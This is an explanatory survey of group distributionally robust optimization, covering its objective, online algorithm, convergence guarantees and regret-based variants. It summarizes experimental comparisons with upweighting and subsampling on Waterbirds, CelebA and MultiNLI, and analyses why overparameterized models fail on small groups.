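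$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) = \min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

Training estimates $L_g$ with the average loss over group $g$'s training examples. The objective doesn't weight groups by size, so the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds count as much as the thousands of landbirds on land. Every training example needs a group label, but the model never receives these labels as input, so it doesn't need them at test time.

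The worst mixture for a given model is a single group, but the model with the lowest worst-group loss usually has two or more groups tied for the highest loss. If one group alone had the highest loss, a small change in the parameters could usually lower that group's loss, and therefore the maximum, even if the other groups' losses rose slightly.

Sagawa and colleagues took the group setting from Hu and colleagues and from work on language models. An earlier statistics paper, *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2014), had a similar idea. It proposed a linear regression that maximizes the explained variance in the worst group of observations. Explained variance here is the improvement over always predicting the average outcome, and is negative if the predictions are worse than that.

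One of their examples has two independent predictors, each with variance 1. The first always has an effect of 1 on the outcome, while the effect of the second varies evenly between −4 and 6. Ordinary least squares gives both a coefficient of 1, which is the average effect. Its explained variance is 2 on average but ranges from −8 to 12 depending on the second predictor's effect. The maximin solution gives the second predictor a coefficient of zero, so its explained variance is 1 whatever that predictor's effect is. More generally, the solution sets an effect to zero if its sign changes between groups. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) calls this a group distributionally robust model.

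*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) used topics as groups. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, so lower is better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When the researchers added news text until reviews made up 10% of the training data, perplexity on reviews rose to 43, although the number of reviews stayed the same. They then sorted sentences into ten topics with a clustering algorithm and applied the tail average (CVaR) described earlier to training, using the worst-performing topics that together made up a chosen share of the data. This reduced perplexity by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by adding news text.

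This result depended on the topics. When Oren and colleagues let the worst case contain any sentences, perplexity exceeded 80, because the hardest sentences were often garbled and unlike those in any real test set.

### The online algorithm

Computing every group's loss over the whole training set before each update would be far too slow for a large dataset. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group and update it along with the model. They start with a weight for each group and repeat four steps:

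1. Draw a group *g*, with every group equally likely, and then draw a training example $(x, y)$ from that group.
2. Compute the loss on the example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \, \ell(\theta; x, y))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

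The step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the group weights change, and $\eta_\theta$ controls how fast the model's parameters change. In practice, the researchers train on small batches of examples with momentum, which smooths the parameter updates.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, each with weight 0.5, and $\eta_q$ = 0.5. The first example drawn is from A and has a loss of 0.2, and the second is from B and has a loss of 1.0.

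| Update | Multiplier | Weights before renormalizing (A, B) | Weights after (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, loss 0.2 | $e^{0.1}$ = 1.105 | 0.553, 0.500 | 0.525, 0.475 |
| B, loss 1.0 | $e^{0.5}$ = 1.649 | 0.525, 0.783 | 0.401, 0.599 |

The first update raises A's weight even though A is the easier group, because a group's weight rises whenever the algorithm draws it and its loss is above zero. The second update more than offsets this by raising B's weight further. The two gradient steps are scaled by 0.525 and 0.599. If the losses stayed the same and the draws kept alternating, B's weight would reach 0.88 after five rounds and 0.98 after ten. But in training the extra weight should lower B's loss, and once it falls below A's, weight begins to shift back to A.

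Drawing the groups with equal probability already gives small groups more influence than they have in ERM. If the weights stayed at their equal starting values, the algorithm would be training on a balanced sample. The exponential update also adjusts each group's weight according to the model's loss on that group.

An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues recalculated the worst topics at every step and put the weight on them, so the weights jump when two topics have nearly equal losses. To keep training stable, Oren and colleagues had to average losses over time and give every topic some minimum weight. Sagawa and colleagues also found the algorithm unstable in some settings. Their own method updates the weights gradually, which avoids the jumps, and it took less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

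### The convergence guarantee

For convex losses, there is a guarantee that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss. A convex loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the parameters, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the highest group loss and the lowest value it could have, for the average of the parameters over *T* steps. Sagawa and colleagues prove that

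$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \leq \frac{2\sqrt{10}\,m}{\sqrt{T}} \, \sqrt{D^2 G^2 + C^2 \log m}$$

The constants $D$, $G$ and $C$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the steepness of the loss and the loss itself. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The bound has the factor *m* at the front because each step gives information about only one of the *m* groups. To compensate, the proof multiplies that group's loss and gradient by *m*, which makes the estimates right on average but much noisier.

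To reduce the gap to ε, the algorithm needs on the order of $m^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ examples. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) reduces this to $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$ by drawing one example from every group at each step. Every algorithm needs at least on the order of $m / \varepsilon^2$ examples, so the newer one is within a factor of order $\log m$ of the best possible. By these formulas, going from 4 groups to 64 multiplies the number of examples by 768 with the original algorithm and by 48 with the newer one.

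*Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) compares bounds that also account for the difficulty of the learning problem. In the best of them, the term for learning the model and the term for handling the groups are added, not multiplied, so extra groups don't require learning everything again for each one. For a fixed training set, *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) gives a method that needs roughly $m\sqrt{\bar{n}}/\varepsilon$ computation, where $\bar{n}$ is the average group size. This is less than $m/\varepsilon^2$ when groups are small or the required precision is high.

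None of these guarantees applies to a neural network, because its loss isn't convex in its parameters. They also concern only how well the algorithm minimizes the worst group's training loss, and a low training loss may not carry over to new examples. On CelebA, group DRO had no advantage over ERM when the network was free to fit every training image.

### Group DRO and upweighting

Upweighting is a much simpler way to help small groups. The developer divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, or samples every group equally often, and then trains as usual. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would count as much as about 62 landbirds on land.

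Upweighting minimizes the plain average of the group losses, which can give a different result from minimizing the highest one. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on two groups, and another has 0.55 on both. Upweighting selects the first because its average loss is lower (0.5 versus 0.55), while group DRO selects the second because its highest loss is lower (0.55 versus 0.9).

Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, some fixed set of group weights makes the group DRO solution a minimizer of the weighted loss. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, with losses θ² on group A and (1 − θ)² + 0.5 on group B. Equal weights give θ = 0.5 and losses of 0.25 and 0.75. Group DRO gives θ = 0.75, where both losses are 0.5625. Weighted training gives the same θ with weights of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B. But these weights depend on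 the group DRO solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

For non-convex losses there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. At the group DRO solution, θ*, the higher of the two losses is 0.6. But minimizing the weighted average loss always gives one of two other parameter values, where one point has a low loss and the other has a loss of 1.0. Suppose the low loss is 0 and both losses are 0.6 at θ*. With equal weights, the average is 0.5 at either of the other two values and 0.6 at θ*. With unequal weights, the average is below 0.5 at one of those values and still 0.6 at θ*. If the losses were convex, this couldn't happen for a θ* between the two values, because the equally weighted average there would be at most 0.5.

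Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on real networks. For each method, they tuned the length of training and a penalty on large parameters, and chose the model with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Dataset | Test accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
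| | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |
| | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On the two photo datasets, upweighting alone produces most of the gain, about 24 of the 28 points on Waterbirds and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. Group DRO's lead over upweighting is about twice its standard error on Waterbirds and one and a half times on CelebA, if the two estimates are independent. Group DRO also had one more setting to tune, an adjustment that makes training fit small groups more closely. Sagawa and colleagues limited the tuning to keep the comparison fair, but the best Waterbirds figure they report for group DRO without the adjustment is 86.0%, below upweighting's 88.0%. The photo results are therefore weak evidence that adapting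 the weights helps.

On MultiNLI, however, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM on both measures, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that inverse-size weights overemphasized the rare group at the others' expense. A small group isn't necessarily hard to fit, and group DRO can reduce the weight of a group that the model already fits well.

Group DRO's average accuracy was lower than ERM's by 3.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the average error rate more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%, which means about 35 more mistakes in 1,000 new photographs with the training set's mix of groups. About 12 of those photographs would show waterbirds on land, and if that was ERM's worst group, group DRO would classify at least three more of them correctly. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on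 how much worse it is for errors to fall repeatedly on the same group.

The Waterbirds results also benefited from an unusually balanced held-out set. The researchers had placed each kind of bird equally often on land and water, as in the test set. They note that a held-out set with the same skew as the training data would make it harder to choose settings by worst-group accuracy.

The groups don't have to be exactly right. In the CelebA experiment with 64 groups, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong penalty on large parameters.

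### Noisy groups and minimax regret

Some of a group's loss may be impossible to remove. Suppose that a random 30% of the labels in one group are wrong. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for two-label classifiers, no model can get the expected loss in that group below 0.61. A model that assigned the right label a probability of only 55% on every example in a second, clean group would have a loss of 0.60 there. That is barely better than guessing, but improving it would not lower group DRO's objective, because the noisy group would still have the highest loss.

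The noisy group can also make the model fit the clean group worse. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) show this in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* with two distributions of numbers. The first always produces 0.1, while the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict a single number for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

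Agarwal and Zhang propose to judge a model by its regret on each distribution, which is the loss beyond what the best available model for that distribution would have:

$$\text{Regret}_g(\theta) = L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta')$$

Minimax regret optimization then minimizes the highest regret instead of the highest loss.

| Prediction | Loss on the constant 0.1 | Loss on the coin flips | Highest loss | Highest regret |
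|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6, which adds 0.21 to the loss on the first distribution and reduces the loss on the second, where most of the loss is unavoidable, by only 0.03. Minimax regret chooses 0.3. In the earlier example with the single parameter θ, group B had a loss of 0.5 that no model could remove. Minimax regret would exclude that 0.5 and choose θ = 0.5, where each group is equally far from its own best loss.

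Oren and colleagues had run into the same problem with language models. News is harder to predict than reviews, so when they compared raw losses, training focused almost entirely on news and the model did poorly on reviews. They corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, taken from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's method also measures performance against a baseline, but that baseline is the same trivial prediction for every group.

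Agarwal and Zhang show with another example that regret isn't always the better criterion. Three models have the following losses, where ε is a tiny positive number.

| Model | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 + ε |

Minimax regret selects the second model over the third, although the second is only negligibly better on distribution 1 and is 0.5 worse on distribution 2. Regret on distribution 1 is measured against the first model, which does far better there than the other two but is useless on distribution 2. Agarwal and Zhang concede that the third model, which DRO selects, is arguably the right choice.

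Subtracting a group's best achievable loss is also difficult in practice, because that loss must be estimated and a small group gives a poor estimate. A large neural network can fit any group's training examples almost perfectly, including their noise, so its estimated best loss is close to zero for every group. Minimizing the highest regret on the training set then becomes the same as minimizing the highest loss. The subtraction helps only if the estimate comes from held-out data or from a model too simple to memorize its examples, like the one Oren and colleagues used.

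Regret also leaves out any loss that the available models can't remove. If a bad camera blurs a group's photographs, regret can be near zero while the error rate is high. A developer who can replace the camera would want to see the raw loss.

### Uses in language-model training

Researchers have since applied the worst-group objective to several stages of language-model training. *RobustDebias* (2026) uses it to reduce social bias, treating sentences that mention gender or religion as groups. Other work applies it to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where people have marked the one they prefer. Ordinary preference training minimizes the average loss over all pairs, so if the pairs come from several populations, the largest can dominate.

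Group Robust Preference Optimization, a method by Ramesh and colleagues, minimizes the loss of the worst group of preferences. As *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes it, training alternates between improving the model and raising the weights of groups with high losses, and scales for group size so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage. *TPO* (2026) points out that this approach, like the group DRO it builds on, protects against changes in how much each group contributes but not against changes within a group, such as new kinds of questions or a change in what its members prefer.

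The most detailed recent results are for mathematical reasoning. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Panaganti, Liang and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 model on about 14,100 problems. The standard method gives every problem equal weight. The model writes four answers to each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the average of the four.

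Panaganti and colleagues grouped the problems by how often the model had recently solved them, so a problem changes group as the model improves. Their first method keeps a moving average of the loss in each group and multiplies the training signal by an exponential function of it, up to a cap. They show that, for fixed groups, exponential weights of this kind correspond to minimizing a smooth version of the highest loss:

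$$\frac{1}{\eta} \log \sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b(\theta)}$$

For *B* groups, this is never below the highest group loss and never more than $(\log B)/\eta$ above it.

The second method changes how many answers the model writes for each problem, keeping the average at four and leaving the weights unchanged. More answers give a less noisy training signal. Under a simple model of that noise, the best number of answers per problem in a group is proportional to the square root of the group's variance. If half the problems have a variance of 1 and the other half a variance of 9, the best split is two answers for each low-variance problem and six for each high-variance one, which lowers the total variance by a fifth.

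The table gives the share of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard training | Reweighted problems | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are about five to seven points at every size. Extra sampling doesn't explain them, because Panaganti and colleagues held the average number of answers per problem constant. But the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and have no error bars. They are also averages over the benchmarks, so they show that emphasizing some problems improved overall performance, but not whether it protected the worst group.

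A smaller experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, does report worst-group accuracy. On a single attempt, it rose from 33.9% with standard training to 37.7% with a more basic form of group DRO and 39.6% with the moving average. The basic form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the version with the moving average spread it across about 24.

The standard method offers some protection against noisy labels when questions are grouped by difficulty. A question with a wrong answer key would always look hard and could get a large weight, but the method scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. If all of them are marked wrong, every relative score is zero and the weight has no effect.

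## Why models that fit the training data perfectly still fail small groups

Group weights also have no effect on losses that are already zero. This limits group DRO when a model is overparameterized, meaning large enough to fit every training example. ResNet-50, for instance, has about 25 million parameters, while Waterbirds has 4,795 training images.

If training has reduced the average loss to 0.002 in one group and 0.001 in three others, group DRO will concentrate on the first group, but it can reduce that group's loss by at most 0.002. Because losses can't be negative, a model with an average training loss of zero has zero loss in every group. It therefore minimizes the objectives of ERM, upweighting and group DRO. Many parameter settings can achieve this, and they may behave very differently on new examples.

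A group's expected loss on new data is its average training loss, written $\hat{L}_g$, plus a generalization gap:

$$L_g(\theta) = \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \delta_g(\theta)$$

Group DRO lowers the highest training loss $\hat{L}_g$ of any group. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, any remaining test loss comes from the generalization gaps $\delta_g$, which the objective does not include.

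### Standard training, a strong penalty and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO under different amounts of regularization, meaning techniques that limit how closely a model fits its training data. One such technique is an L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda \|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. For the strong penalty, they raised λ from 0.0001, the standard value for their image networks, to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Another technique is early stopping, for which they kept the standard settings but ended training after a small, fixed number of passes through the data.

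The table gives worst-group accuracy on the training and test data.

| Regularization | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
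| | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard regularization, both ERM and group DRO fitted the training data almost perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues write that they found "no improvements" in worst-group test accuracy from group DRO, but their figures show that it beat ERM by 17 percentage points on Waterbirds and by less than one point on MultiNLI, with no gain on CelebA.

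If the worst group both times was the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, that rise is more than six times its standard error. Differences between training runs could still explain part of it, because the training set has so few images of this group. The group weights may also matter early in training, when losses are still large, and lead the network to a different perfect fit, even though any perfect fit is optimal under both objectives.

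With a strong penalty, the networks could no longer fit every training example, so the choice of objective mattered much more. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy above 93%, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set. ERM fitted the worst group poorly, and its test accuracy on that group fell from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds. With early stopping it was 6.7%, because such a small group contributes little to the average loss that ERM minimizes until the model has fitted nearly everything else.

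Regularization alone doesn't protect small groups, and combined with ERM it can harm them. But it narrows the generalization gap, so a method that does well on the worst group in training is more likely to do well on that group on new data. The best form of regularization depends on the model. A stronger L2 penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 11 points.

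### Adjusting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, the generalization gap varied between groups. With group DRO on Waterbirds, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to test for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Groups with the same training loss would therefore still differ in test loss.

Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this with a group adjustment, which adds a rough estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

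$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \Big\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

$n_g$ is the number of training examples in group *g*, and *C* is a constant the developer tunes on held-out data. The square root comes from statistical bounds on overfitting, many of which shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

With *C* = 2, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Group DRO then treats the two groups as equally bad when the training loss is 0.23 higher on the landbirds. This makes the model fit the small group more closely than the large one. The adjustment would have no effect in ERM, because it would add the same constant to every model's average loss.

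On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group error by more than a third. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%, so average error nearly doubled. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy barely changed. Setting *C* = 2 gave the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out Waterbirds images. At *C* = 4, the model did better on small groups but worse on large ones.

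The adjustment still depends on regularization. If the model can bring every group's training loss to zero, a perfect fit is again optimal because it lowers the adjusted objective to its minimum, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ for the smallest group.

### Larger models under upweighting

A model can fit its training data more closely with weaker regularization or more parameters. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested whether adding parameters also hurts the worst group. They trained with upweighting, which is easier to analyse than group DRO.

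The CelebA experiments used ResNet-10, a small image network, and varied the width of its layers from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiments passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network and turned the output into between 1 and 10,000 random features. The only part trained was a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on these features.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
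|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| | Large enough to fit all the data | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| | Large enough to fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% or more |

Average test error, by contrast, was lower for the large models. Their error rates were highest on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they had classified every training image from those groups correctly.

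With ERM, which doesn't upweight any examples, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Upweighting helped small models, but this benefit disappeared as the models grew, so the large upweighted models were no better, or hardly better, than those trained with ERM.

A large model could avoid this failure by using the same patterns as the small model and memorizing the few training examples that those patterns get wrong. The researchers used simulated data to find out why training leads to a different solution.

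### Counting the examples to memorize

In the simulations, each of 3,000 training examples had a label and a spurious attribute, both either +1 or −1. The two matched in the majority, which made up 90% of the examples. The model received 100 core features, each equal to the label plus noise with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious features, each equal to the attribute plus noise with a variance of 1.

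Averaging the 100 core features reduces the variance of their noise to 1, so the average identifies the label about 84% of the time. Averaging the spurious features identifies the attribute almost perfectly, and the attribute matches the label 90% of the time. A rule based on the core features would misclassify about 480 training examples, while one based on the spurious features would misclassify the 300 in the minority. A model that fits every training example therefore has to memorize fewer of them if it uses the spurious features.

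The results matched this explanation. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. The large models did very well on majority examples but poorly on new minority examples. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the signal from the spurious features and left only noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

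They then varied the two quantities that affect the count, the majority's share of the data and the noise in the spurious features. With equal numbers of matching and non-matching examples, a rule based on the spurious features would misclassify 1,500 training examples, and large models had lower worst-group error than any small model. Large models also lost their disadvantage when the spurious features were much noisier, and small models did better only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only if the majority was large enough and the spurious features were informative enough, but it lowered average error in every case.

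### The theorem and the idea of its proof

Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a linear classifier. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and *N* noise features that carry no information about the label. The noise features let the classifier memorize training examples. When *N* is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so adding weight along one example's noise vector changes the classifier's score for that example and barely affects the others.

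The theorem applies when at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples are in the majority, the minority has at least 100 examples, the spurious feature has almost no noise, and the core feature has a noise variance of at least 1. If *N* is large enough, the classifier's worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. With no noise features, a classifier trained with the minority upweighted can have a worst-group error below 1/4 in the same kind of setting, given enough data.

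The proof begins with a known fact about logistic regression. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, then as regularization shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Up to a change of scale, this is the classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every example a margin of at least 1:

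$$\min_{w} \|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \, (w \cdot x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every } i$$

Training therefore selects the perfect fit with the smallest squared norm $\|w\|_2^2$. The proof compares how large this norm must be for a classifier that uses the spurious feature and for one that uses the core feature.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular and each has squared length $s^2$. To raise the margin of one example by $r$ through memorization, the classifier must add $r^2/s^2$ to its squared norm.

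**Using the spurious feature.** If this feature has no noise, a weight of 1 on it gives every majority example a margin of exactly 1. Each minority example gets a margin of −1, so memorization has to raise it by 2, which costs $4/s^2$. With $n_{\min}$ minority examples, the squared norm is

$$1 + \frac{4\, n_{\min}}{s^2}$$

**Using the core feature.** If the noise in this feature has a variance of 1, many examples fall short of the required margin in every group, whatever weight the classifier puts on the feature. Even at the best weight, the average cost of making up the shortfall is about $0.46/s^2$ per example. With *n* examples in total, the squared norm is at least about

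$$\frac{0.46\, n}{s^2}$$

The penalty for relying on the spurious feature grows with the size of the minority, and the penalty for relying on the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set. With enough data, the spurious feature has the lower penalty when the minority makes up less than about 12% of the examples. At 10%, the share in the simulations, the penalties per training example are about 0.40 for the spurious feature and 0.46 for the core feature, in units of $1/s^2$. When the minority is one example in 2,001, they are 0.002 and 0.46.

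Memorization doesn't help the classifier on new data, because a new example's noise vector is almost perpendicular to those of all the training examples. The spurious feature then determines the predicted label, which is wrong for the minority.

The calculation compares only the two extremes. The full proof also covers classifiers that use both features, which is partly why its conditions are so strict. They require more than 200,000 examples and a minority of at most 0.05%, whereas the simulations showed the same effect with 3,000 examples and a minority of 10%. The theorem shows that the failure can happen but doesn't predict when it will in a real network. Sagawa and colleagues also caution that a network might favour a spurious feature for other reasons, such as the core feature being more complex rather than noisier.

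### Why subsampling works and upweighting doesn't

The max-margin classifier is the same with or without upweighting. For an example with a large margin *m*, the logistic loss is approximately $e^{-m}$. If upweighting multiplies it by *k*, the result is

$$k\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log k)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by log *k*. A waterbird on land has about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which is equivalent to reducing its margin by 4.1. This matters when margins are around 5. But with separable data and no regularization, training keeps making the weights larger, and every margin grows without limit. At a margin of 1,000, a difference of 4.1 is negligible.

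This also explains why a strong penalty or early stopping makes upweighting work again, because both keep the margins small. In further experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, strong regularization greatly reduced the worst-group error of large upweighted models but didn't help ERM.

Subsampling removes examples from the training set, so the classifier no longer has to fit them. Once the groups are the same size, the spurious attribute is no longer associated with the label, and using it no longer reduces how much the model has to memorize. Even a very large model then memorizes less by using the core feature.

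On CelebA, subsampling keeps 1,387 images from each of the four groups, which together make up 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for a small network trained on the whole set with upweighting. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampled data, larger models did better on both measures. But the best average error with ERM was 4.6%, so the lower worst-group error came with more than twice the average error.

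*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that making the groups the same size lowers worst-group error for a max-margin classifier on heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are fairly common. The classifier's boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a larger group tends to have more of them, which can push the boundary toward the smaller group. Balancing the groups removes this imbalance.

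### How simple balancing compares with group DRO

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether balancing the data could replace more elaborate methods. They trained each method with 50 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and regularization strength, and repeated each combination five times. They chose the settings and when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. CivilComments is a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or harmless.

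| Worst-group test accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Upweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The three methods that use group labels in training differ significantly only on MultiNLI, where group DRO leads by more than eight points. Subsampling was the fastest, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO.

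Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Only about 7% of its training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling removes the spurious correlation but discards about 96% of the data, while group DRO can adjust its weights more gradually. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

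ERM did far better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in the group DRO paper, where its worst-group accuracy was 47.8% on CelebA and 63.7% on Waterbirds. Both papers used ResNet-50, so much of the gap seems to come from tuning, including of learning rate and batch size. But this tuning required group labels for the held-out data. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell to 57.9% for ERM, 65.6% for group DRO and 68.4% for subsampling.

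Restricting the comparison to models with a weak regularization penalty and no early stopping lowered mean worst-group accuracy by 12 points for upweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. The max-margin argument predicts this pattern, although it covers linear classifiers and these models were deep networks.

Upweighting with early stopping may work partly because it resembles subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues upweighted by drawing every group equally often, which repeats rare examples many times before all the common ones have been drawn. On Waterbirds, training for their best upweighted model stopped after three passes. By then, sampling would have drawn each waterbird on land about 64 times on average, but only about 64% of the landbirds on land at least once.

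Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first in practice. They also ask whether these benchmarks test newer methods well, since small fractions of the data are enough for competitive results. Either the tasks are too easy, or the methods that keep all the data use it poorly.

### Does a larger model hurt the worst group?

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, argue that overparameterized models can perform well on small groups without a fundamental change in how developers train them. They locate the bias in the final classification layer. After ordinary training, they either retrain that layer on the features the network has already learned or change the threshold at which the model assigns each label. With these corrections, larger models could improve both average and worst-group performance.

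If a network gave most blond men a score of 0.3 for "blond" and most dark-haired men a score of 0.01, a threshold of 0.5 would label them all as dark-haired, but a threshold of 0.1 would separate them. The network would have learned to distinguish the two groups, and only the threshold would be wrong. Lowering it wouldn't help if the scores overlapped, or if many dark-haired women had scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Menon and colleagues claim an improvement only "in certain settings".

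Their argument doesn't contradict the Waterbirds experiment in the 2020 paper. That experiment used a fixed pretrained network and varied only the size of the classifier on top of it, so the larger models' extra errors couldn't have come from worse pretrained features.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained several families of image and language models, varying their depth and width, until they fitted the data almost perfectly. They used ERM, which needs no group labels for training. Larger models never had clearly worse worst-group accuracy. With pretrained models, worst-group accuracy improved with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but stayed about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than the pretrained ResNet-18. For models trained from scratch, size made little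 difference.

These results are compatible with the 2020 paper, which also found that size made little difference to the worst group under ERM. Pham and colleagues didn't test the upweighted objective, where the harm had appeared. Their comparison also starts with models that could already fit the data, while the 2020 paper found the sharpest contrast between models that could fit it and models that couldn't. A larger pretrained network may also have learned better features before it was trained on Waterbirds, so the improvement may reflect pretraining as much as size. That would explain why it disappears in models trained from scratch.

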